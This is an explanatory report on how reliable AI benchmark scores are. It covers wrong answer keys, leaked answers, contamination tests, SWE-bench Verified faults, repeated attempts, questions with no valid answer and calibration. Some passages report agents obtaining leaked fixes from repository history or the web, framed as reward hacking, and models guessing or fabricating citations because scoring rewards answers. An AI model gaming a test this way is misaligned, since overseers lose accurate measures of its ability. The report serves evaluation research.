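On easier questions, when models have agreed on an answer that differs from the key, they have usually been right. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Yue and Vance of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and found 69 on which all 12 gave the same answer but the key differed. They resolved 63 of these. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61.

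Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a wrong answer key on other tests. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice test about images, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three disputed questions from harder tests, which found independent support for a wrong key in only one. Three questions are too few to estimate a rate, but models that share a gap in knowledge will agree on wrong answers.

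An audit that looks only at disagreements also misses errors that the model and the key share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports that many answers counted as model mistakes were actually annotator mistakes. It doesn't claim the higher accuracy this implies, because its reviewers hadn't checked the cases where model and annotator agreed. In the MMLU study, checking only the questions where every model disagreed with the key would have missed 51 of 85 errors that human experts had already found.

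The auditors took precautions against these problems. Epoch AI promised to release corrected scores only after a thorough human review. OpenAI's engineers formed their own judgement from the task, tests and reference solution before reading the automated analysis. Zhai and colleagues did not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was right, and left final decisions to experts. But Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, and OpenAI also sells models that compete on SWE-Bench Pro.

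On HLE, GPT-5.2 got about 40% of the untouched questions right but 52% of the repaired ones, and DeepSeek got roughly 31% and 47%. Biased repairs could explain these gaps, if they moved the keys towards the models' answers. The original filter would also produce this pattern, since an easy question could get into the exam only if its key was wrong. To tell these explanations apart, experts would have to solve a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing the key or any model's answer.

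## How answers leak into benchmarks, and the experiments that detect it

Leaked answers raise benchmark scores, whereas wrong answer keys mostly lower them. Leaks don't make a model any better at open problems, which have no answers to leak, so anyone forecasting results on open problems from a benchmark score needs to know roughly how much of the score came from leaks.

### How the answers get in

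The simplest leak is an exact copy of the test in a model's training data. Developers collect that data from the web and from public code sites, where many benchmarks are also published, and their attempts to filter the benchmarks out sometimes fail. Olmo 3 is one of the few modern models whose training data is public. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) found that this data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test questions, which are logic puzzles. The copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The Olmo team, which reports its own ZebraLogic scores, has since fixed the error.

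Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for reworded duplicates, meaning training items that set the same task as a test question or supply the idea needed to solve it. They searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the rest. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, and so did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. It's debatable whether all of these duplicates count as contamination. One MBPP duplicate is a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers write all the time, and a model that learned from it has learned some programming. But the test question still isn't new to the model, so its score is a poor guide to how well it solves new problems.

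Translated copies are harder to find because they share almost no text with the original. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) studies this kind of contamination in Arabic.

A model with web access can look up the answer during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three degrees of contamination: a search returns links to the benchmark's own pages, the agent opens a page that contains the question, or it opens one that contains both the question and the answer. They tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web before it answers, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set, it came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

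Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure is unreliable. It matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 with no leak of any kind (20.8%). These are different sets of questions, and a four-point gap between such small samples could easily be luck. The agent found an actual answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points.

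Anthropic's correction to its own BrowseComp score for Claude Opus 4.6 was smaller still, from 86.81% to 86.57%. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, and an improved detector flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right.

Coding benchmarks can also leak answers through a project's change history. Their tasks usually come from bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the repository that holds a project's code also records every change to it. If a benchmark's operators copy the full repository into the test environment, they copy the fix too. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that read a bug description, searched the history for the issue number and opened the change that had fixed the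 bug. A human developer would have done the same, so this is more a fault in the benchmark than misbehaviour by the agent. The usual defence, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes, is to delete all history after the original bug report and block network access, since the same fix is often on the web.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured both leaks on SWE-Bench Pro for Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of the tasks with access to the web and the history, and 73.0% without it. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study, so the company can't have picked these numbers to make itself look good. The older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point.

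Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, studied the history leak alone and found that it inflated affected models' scores on the public version of SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9%. Jain saw models try to find an existing fix more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

Privileged access leaks a benchmark to the developer, but not necessarily to the model. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath is the best-known case. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, object that selective access to a private benchmark gives some developers an unfair advantage, and that outsiders can't verify the results. Both complaints are fair, but the recent scores limit how much the access could have mattered. Before the June 2026 revision, OpenAI couldn't see 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. The revision removed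 seven problems, so OpenAI hadn't seen at least 13 of the remaining 41. GPT-6 Astra's score is equivalent to missing one problem in 41, so it solved at least 12 of those 13. Unless OpenAI's access widened with the revision, leaked solutions can't explain that result, although practice on the 28 problems it could see might have helped.

A developer can also overfit to a public test without training on it, by scoring every new version of a model and keeping the best. Suppose 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 50%, and chance affects each score independently. On a 30-question test, the standard error is 9 points, and the best of the 20 scores will be about 17 points too high on average. On a 500-question test, it will be about 4 points too high. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so the real effect is probably smaller.

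### How much a leak adds

Suppose a model can work out the answers to a share a of a benchmark's items, and has memorised the answers to a share c. If the memorised items are as hard as the rest, then

observed accuracy = a + c(1 − a)

Memorising an answer raises the score only if the model would otherwise have got that item wrong, which is the case for a share 1 − a of the memorised items, where a is the model's true accuracy. For example, suppose a model with a = 60% has memorised a share c = 20% of the answers to a 500-item benchmark, or 100 answers. It would have got 60 of those right anyway, so the leak adds 40 correct answers to the 300 it can solve, and it scores 340 out of 500, or 68%. It would rank above a better model with a true accuracy of 65% and no leaked answers.

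The same formula works for answers that a model looks up. In Jain's audit, 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 55% of all tasks, came from finding the existing fix. With a = 73% and c = 55%, the formula gives 88%, and the observed score was 87.1%. The leak added only 14 points because the model could have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

Leaks also explain little of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores. In the earlier Rasch example, a model with 94% on the benchmark solved 3.1% of the open problems. If it had memorised half of the benchmark, its true accuracy would be 88%, and its predicted solve rate on the open problems would be 1.5%. Most of the drop from 94% would still come from the open problems being harder.

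A model can memorise an answer and still fail to use it. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work by Magar and Schwartz that found this. According to *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), models used stored examples more when the models were larger and the examples appeared more often in training. If a model uses a stored answer with probability u on items it would otherwise miss, the inflation is only cu(1 − a).

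In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) planted leaks, which makes it possible to estimate u. The experiment had 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options. An arbitrary private key determined which option was correct, so a model that hadn't seen the key could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model on the keys to different halves of the tasks, then compared their results on the same tasks. On tasks whose keys they hadn't seen, the versions scored about 25%. Seeing the keys added 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and programming language.

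Every task in the exposed half had leaked, so c = 1, and the models could have gained about 75 points. They therefore used the leaked fact only 4% to 14% of the time (u), though each key had appeared 64 times in training. These values probably don't carry over to real benchmarks, because the experiment used two open models and applied the extra training at reduced strength. But they show that finding a test question in the training data isn't enough to tell how much it raised the score.

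The formula can also underestimate a leak, because it assumes that memorising an item raises the score only on that item. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than versions trained without those 500 examples.

For Olmo 3, the evidence for that gain is fairly weak (p = 0.037), and part of the gap arose because the comparison version got worse during training. The results for the two Qwen models were clearer. The training mix was also unusually concentrated, with one example in 20 about MuSR. The researchers estimate that four duplicates of a given question per 10,000 examples is a realistic rate, but they duplicated 125 questions at once.

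### What each detection method misses

Developers who have the training data can search it for text that also occurs in the test. GPT-3's developers looked for matching runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's for matching runs of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues tried these filters and several others on the reworded duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

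When a model's training data is secret, researchers often give the model the first part of a test question and check whether it can complete it. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the exact remaining text 54.6% of the time. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) used seven small open models to measure how often such tests give wrong results.

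The false alarms came mainly from short endings. Under a looser rule that accepts near matches, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems that had at most eight words left, but 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. Anand also tested problems from the 2026 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition held after all seven models were released. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models completed 6.2% of them exactly. Many AIME problems end with a request such as "Find m+n", which is easy to guess. Given 60% or less of the text, the models completed none exactly, so this criticism doesn't undermine the well-known Qwen result.

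The method can also miss leaks. Two models that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no recall of MATH-500, though the 7B Qwen model they partly came from had reproduced more than half of it. Later training may have removed their recall of the exact wording but kept the benefit of having seen the problems. Anand treats this as only a possible missed leak.

Other memory tests have similar limits. In one, the tester hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, but some new questions had patterns that may have made the hidden option guessable. Another test checks whether a model assigns higher probability to a benchmark's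 questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. This gives a valid p-value, but *Excess Separability* notes that it detects only leaks of the whole file, not questions that leaked one at a time or in other wording.

Researchers can also compare scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff, or on original and rewritten versions of the same questions. Unlike the memory tests, these comparisons directly measure the effect of a leak. But scores can also fall because the new questions are harder than the old ones, or because rewriting made a question harder or merely unfamiliar.

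### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found both leaks and faulty tests, whose effects on scores partly cancelled out. The benchmark's tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable test, and AI companies soon routinely quoted their scores on it when they released models.

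By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February OpenAI stopped reporting its SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

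In 49 of these, the tests required some detail of the original programmers' solution. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests covered features that the task didn't ask for. For example, one change to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three. The remaining seven had assorted faults.

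Because OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with, 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score 83.6%, so the best model, at 80.9%, was either solving nearly all the sound tasks or passing some of the faulty ones.

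There is good evidence that models were passing faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework, had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A model that hadn't been trained on material from later versions of Django would have been unlikely to include it.

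OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each task's description, original fix and tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out details it hadn't supplied. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details for some tasks. From a fragment of one bug report, GPT-5.2-Chat gave the exact condition that the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word. From only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task's description and fix, including line numbers.

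GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions. OpenAI used a second model to check for that, and people reviewed the strongest examples. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the probe gives no value for c. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports two kinds of leak that don't depend on memorization. Some bug reports stated the fix, and some models read later human fixes in the repository's history.

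In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted how many tasks models recalled. They showed each model the bug reports piece by piece, without any of the code, and people judged whether its replies contained details it hadn't been given. Each model showed clear recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure appears to include tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well could sometimes guess. If c were 18% and a model always used what it remembered, a score of 80.9% would correspond to a true accuracy of 77%.

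### Freshly written questions

The cleanest test for leaks is to write new questions that match the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems. GSM1k, its new set, has about 1,200 problems of the same style and intended difficulty. Yi-6B-Chat scored 43.7% on GSM8k but 35.7% on GSM1k, and Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 75.2% and 69.0%. The strongest models of the time scored little or no lower on GSM1k.

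Some of the smaller drops are weak evidence. Gemma 7B's score fell by 4.3 points, with a reported p-value of 0.014. The paper describes its test as two-tailed but reports one-tailed p-values, so this one should be 0.028. In a table with many models, a few results like that will turn up by chance. The drops of seven or eight points are too large to dismiss as chance.

MathArena takes its questions from new mathematics competitions instead of writing them. By late 2025, Balunovic and colleagues had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. They usually ran the available models within a few days of each competition, with four attempts at each problem, and they flagged any model released after the competition.

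They also looked for leaks in the 2024 AIME by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on the 2025 AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for any change in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than expected after this adjustment, and a preview version of QwQ-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

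Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, though, so for a model with a true accuracy of 80% in both years, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. Averaging four attempts at each problem reduces the noise from the model's answers, but not from the organisers' choice of problems. The fact that many models showed the same pattern adds little evidence, because they all took the same 60 problems. If the 2025 set happened to suit models less well than people, every model's score would have dropped. However, neither objection explains a drop as large as 40 points.

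New competitions have some leaks too. Eight of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, and one from HMMT 2025, were already online in a similar form. Most were easy, and Balunovic and colleagues concluded that they didn't affect the overall results. They also report that reasoning models' performance on older competitions generalised well to newer ones, so the older scores reflected real ability, though leaks had inflated them.

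Matching the difficulty of new and old tasks can be much harder in coding. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 tasks created after its release. Leaked answers could explain the gap, but the newer tasks may also be harder.

### Rewritten questions

Rewriting a benchmark question is supposed to keep its difficulty constant. GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in 2024, turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates with changeable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. Models generally did worse on the new versions, but the drop was small for the strongest models. With 100 original questions and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is three points, so a drop of a point or two could easily be chance. Adding an irrelevant remark to the question cut accuracy by far more, up to 65%. Failing to ignore a distraction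 is a real weakness, but a model that had never seen the original question could have it too.

MATH-Perturb (2025) made two kinds of changes to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH: small edits that left the original solution method intact, and larger ones that made it fail. On the problems with larger edits, OpenAI's o1-mini lost 16.5 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9. Some models kept applying the old method where it no longer worked, which suggests they had memorised procedures. But a problem that needs a different method may also be harder, so a drop in accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish memorisation from added difficulty. Balunovic and colleagues worry instead that rewritten problems in general depend on the same patterns of reasoning as the originals, so a model trained on the originals would still have an advantage.

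Chen and colleagues came closer to separating memory from sensitivity to wording, because they changed one thing at a time in SWE-bench Verified. These are the shares of tasks that three models solved:

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Bug report reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Project's own names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
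| Code reordered within files | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Rewording the bug report made no difference to two of the models and little to the third, so they weren't relying on its exact phrasing. Replacing the names of files, functions and classes lowered all three models' scores by at least six points. The score of a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points under all four changes, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

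The loss from new names may reflect lost familiarity with the code rather than lost access to leaked answers. Someone who knows Django can find the relevant file quickly, even for a bug nobody has fixed. More than 80% of the extra steps that the models took under the full set of changes went into exploring the code. In one case, the agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

Chen and colleagues also applied the changes to the 110 newer tasks, to check that they didn't simply make tasks harder. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% both with and without the changes. This supports the memory explanation only weakly, because 110 tasks are too few to reliably show a drop like the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the model lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss here would have taken it from 19 solved tasks to 14 or 15, a fall of about four points, and the standard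 error of a score this low on 110 tasks is 3.6 points.

Rewriting tests can also miss leaks, because a model can keep its score on a reworded question by remembering the answer. In Singh's experiment with planted leaks, having seen the answer key still gave an advantage of 3.2 to 10.3 points after Singh reworded the tasks, almost the same as on the original wording, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after more thorough changes to their data structures or programming interfaces. The unchanged scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini on reworded bug reports therefore don't rule out that the models memorised some of the fixes.

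## Repeated attempts, unanswerable questions and stated confidence

Even a benchmark with no leaked questions and a perfect answer key would measure only how often a model is right. Someone who relies on the model also needs to know whether it would be right again on another attempt and whether it can detect when it has no good answer. Researchers have measured both, but almost entirely on questions with known answers.

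### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over k attempts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of succeeding every time = p^k

Averaged over a benchmark's problems, the first quantity is pass@k. The second is all-k success, which researchers often write as pass^k. The two are equal when k is 1, and they move apart quickly:

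| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |

A model with 90% accuracy will solve only 59% of problems five times in a row if it has the same 90% chance on every problem, but 90% of them if it always solves the same ones.

The two GPT-5 Pro runs from October 2025 fall between these extremes. Epoch AI did one run in the ChatGPT web app, with web search, and the other on its own scaffold. Of the 48 private FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, the model solved six in each run, eight (17%) at least once and four (8%) both times. If the model had a one-in-eight chance on every problem, it would have solved less than one problem in both runs on average, so its successes were concentrated on a few problems it could usually solve. Five of the eight were among the 20 problems that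 OpenAI couldn't see, so OpenAI's access to the others doesn't explain the result.

In a larger experiment the same month, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems then in Tiers 1 to 3 and found where repeated attempts stop helping.

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
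| 32 | 134 | 46% |

If two runs each solved about 85 problems and together solved 101, they had about 69 in common, a consistency of roughly 80%. After 32 runs, 156 problems remained unsolved. If every problem had a 29% chance of being solved on each run, 32 runs would almost certainly have solved them all. Epoch AI picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and made 100 more attempts at each, and none succeeded.

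That doesn't prove those ten were out of reach, since 132 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. A problem that takes ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, would need about 700 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one correct solution. Some of the 156 were probably impossible because they were themselves faulty, as the later audit found faults in 43% of the problems in these tiers.

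### Questions with no valid answer

Of the 439 questions in SOOHAK, a mathematics benchmark from May 2026, 99 have no valid answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (*Soohak*, 2026) took these from submissions that their reviewers had rejected because a question contradicted itself, lacked an assumption or had more than one answer, so the flaws are of a kind that mathematicians really make. A model gets credit only for identifying the flaw, not for giving a definite answer or for declining without engaging with the mathematics.

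The other 340 questions, the Challenge set, have known answers and are mostly at graduate or research level. Eleven models made three attempts at every question. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Challenge, average | Flawed questions, average | Flawed questions, at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 41% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 43% | 62% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 14% | 30% | 42% |
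| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% | 27% | 33% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 49% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 3% | 5% |

No model averaged more than 50% on the flawed questions. GLM-5, which came closest, identified 74% of the flaws at least once, so it found many of them on some attempts but not others.

Rankings change when the flawed questions count. Son and colleagues combined the two sets with an easier companion set, SOOHAK-Mini. Gemini 3 Pro leads when the flawed questions are left out, but including them puts GPT-5 ahead by 61.3 to 58.4 and drops Kimi-2.5 three places. These combined scores count a question as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds, which favors a model that detects flaws only occasionally. Gemini 3 Pro stays just ahead on the single-attempt averages, by 47.8 to 47.2.

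The Challenge scores also put some models at a disadvantage, because most questions got into that set only if several large open-weight models (models that anyone can download), including Qwen3-235B, had failed them. A model could also score well on the flawed questions by calling every hard question flawed, so that score means little without the rate at which the model calls sound questions flawed.

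Giving a model more compute didn't help it notice flaws. With more reasoning effort and a longer token budget, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, went from solving 19% of the Challenge questions at least once in three attempts to solving 30%. Its score on the flawed questions went from 61% to 56%, a drop that could be chance with only 99 questions. All eleven models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The gap between solving problems and noticing flawed ones may or may not have closed since.

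SOOHAK also tested people, and the results bear on construct validity. Five teams of five had a nominal four and a half hours to answer 79 questions from across the benchmark's levels without AI. The team of PhD-level researchers scored below the best undergraduate teams, whose members had trained for mathematical olympiads. Son and colleagues conclude that the test mainly rewarded contest-style reasoning under time pressure, not research expertise.

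### Whether marking teaches models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest that models answer questions they should decline because benchmark scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks, like FrontierMath, give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help a model's score. Even guessing a stranger's birthday earns a point about once in 365 tries. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined used this kind of marking, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

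That follows from arithmetic, but the claim that developers who pursue these scores end up with models that guess is more debatable. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the earlier penalty rule solved for the penalty instead of the threshold, so a 75% threshold needs a penalty of three points.

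The 2026 journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Two OpenAI models show how accuracy can favour the less trustworthy one:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Precision | 21% | 43% |

When both models were instructed to always guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. But only about one in eleven of its extra answers was right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

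The experimenters also had four stronger models answer each question twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. This safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the question stated the marking rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested, including zero.

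These results support the claim that accuracy rewards guessing, but they also count against a strong version of the argument, because developers can evidently resist the pressure this marking creates. OpenAI made both small models while the usual benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining, yet one abstained 24 times as often as the other. On SOOHAK's flawed questions, models from competing developers ranged from 3% to 49%.

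*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a different objection. A model may give a false answer because it lacks the knowledge or because training rewarded it for answering, and Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. The 2026 paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer, which changes the honest response but keeps the model's knowledge about the same.

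Changing only the reward during training is another way to isolate the incentive. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that when developers use a benchmark like GSM8K as a training signal, a response without a number gets no reward, so training favours giving a number. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard problems from MATH with different penalties for wrong answers and no penalty for abstaining.

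| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

With a penalty of one point, the model's accuracy fell by one percentage point and its errors fell by nearly half. This is good evidence that the reward, and not just missing knowledge, had caused many of the errors. At a penalty of ten, the model gave up about three right answers for each wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made a model abstain on everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

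It's less clear whether a warning in the prompt can have the same effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models still typically abstained on less than 1% of questions. In the SimpleQA experiments, models did abstain more as the stated stakes rose. The difference may come from the newer models or from the questions, since a model may find it easier to recognise an unfamiliar name than a faulty chain of reasoning. Either way, the models didn't abstain enough. On SimpleQA, with penalties of three or nine points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

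### Calibration, and telling right answers from wrong ones

A model can also give a confidence level with each answer. It is calibrated if that confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence. If 80 of the first group and 60 of the second are right, the model is ten percentage points overconfident on the first group and calibrated on the second, so its average calibration error is five points.

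Good calibration isn't enough to make a model trustworthy. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error at all. More realistically, a model might report 70% confidence in every answer and be right 70% of the time. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. That takes discrimination, which here means the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. (The discrimination parameter in item response theory is a different quantity.)

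Faulty answer keys also distort measured calibration, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. In 2025, most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's wrong keys can account for only part of that error.

### Reliability scores for AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured both consistency and confidence in AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They used 165 general tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 of the 50 tasks from τ-bench's simulation of airline customer service. An earlier audit had found only those 26 sound. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded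 the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random, and they asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness to those changes, and predictability, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. They report safety separately because a good average could hide rare disasters. A later survey, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), keeps these four dimensions and adds recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems or retain memory.

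Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had risen much more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports agents' accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0% and their reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The two ranges aren't directly comparable, though. Even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 for robustness, which left little room for improvement on a third of the reliability score. Consistency of outcomes also has a high floor for weak agents. For each task, the researchers calculate

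outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. With five attempts per task, an agent with 16.7% accuracy can't average below about 0.47, however erratic it is, whereas one with 50% accuracy can score as low as 0.04. Part of the apparent stagnation therefore comes from how the score works.

The separate measures are more mixed. The calibration score (where 1 is perfect) rises from 0.36 for the least accurate agent to 0.80 for the most accurate, while discrimination falls slightly, from 0.57 to 0.54. The most accurate agent was therefore barely better than chance at telling its successes from its failures, and this comparison doesn't have the problem of a high floor. Other agents did better, with discrimination scores of up to 0.75.

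GPT-5.5's consistency looks better when expressed as the chance that it repeats a success. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.83, which imply that after one success on a task, it would succeed again about 93% of the time. On GAIA, where Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* lists 62.8% accuracy, the equivalent figure is about 80%, estimated from its average consistency across both benchmarks.

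These estimates come from two benchmarks, one of them very small, with a single scaffold for each. The final version of the study corrected a formula that had given zero consistency to any task with mixed results. It also fixed a problem that meant some agents could find GAIA's answers in a leftover file or on websites that hosted copies.

### Why reliability may not carry over to open problems

All these experiments used questions with known answers, except for SOOHAK's flawed questions, and someone had already found those flaws. A model could be reliable on such questions and still produce mostly wrong solutions to open problems, because it solves so few of them.

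Suppose a model checks its own work before presenting a solution, and the check passes 95% of its correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones. On a benchmark where 94% of its solutions are correct before the check, 99% of those it presents will be correct. On a set of open problems where only 3% are correct, the same check gives

precision = (0.03 × 0.95) / (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.10) = 23%

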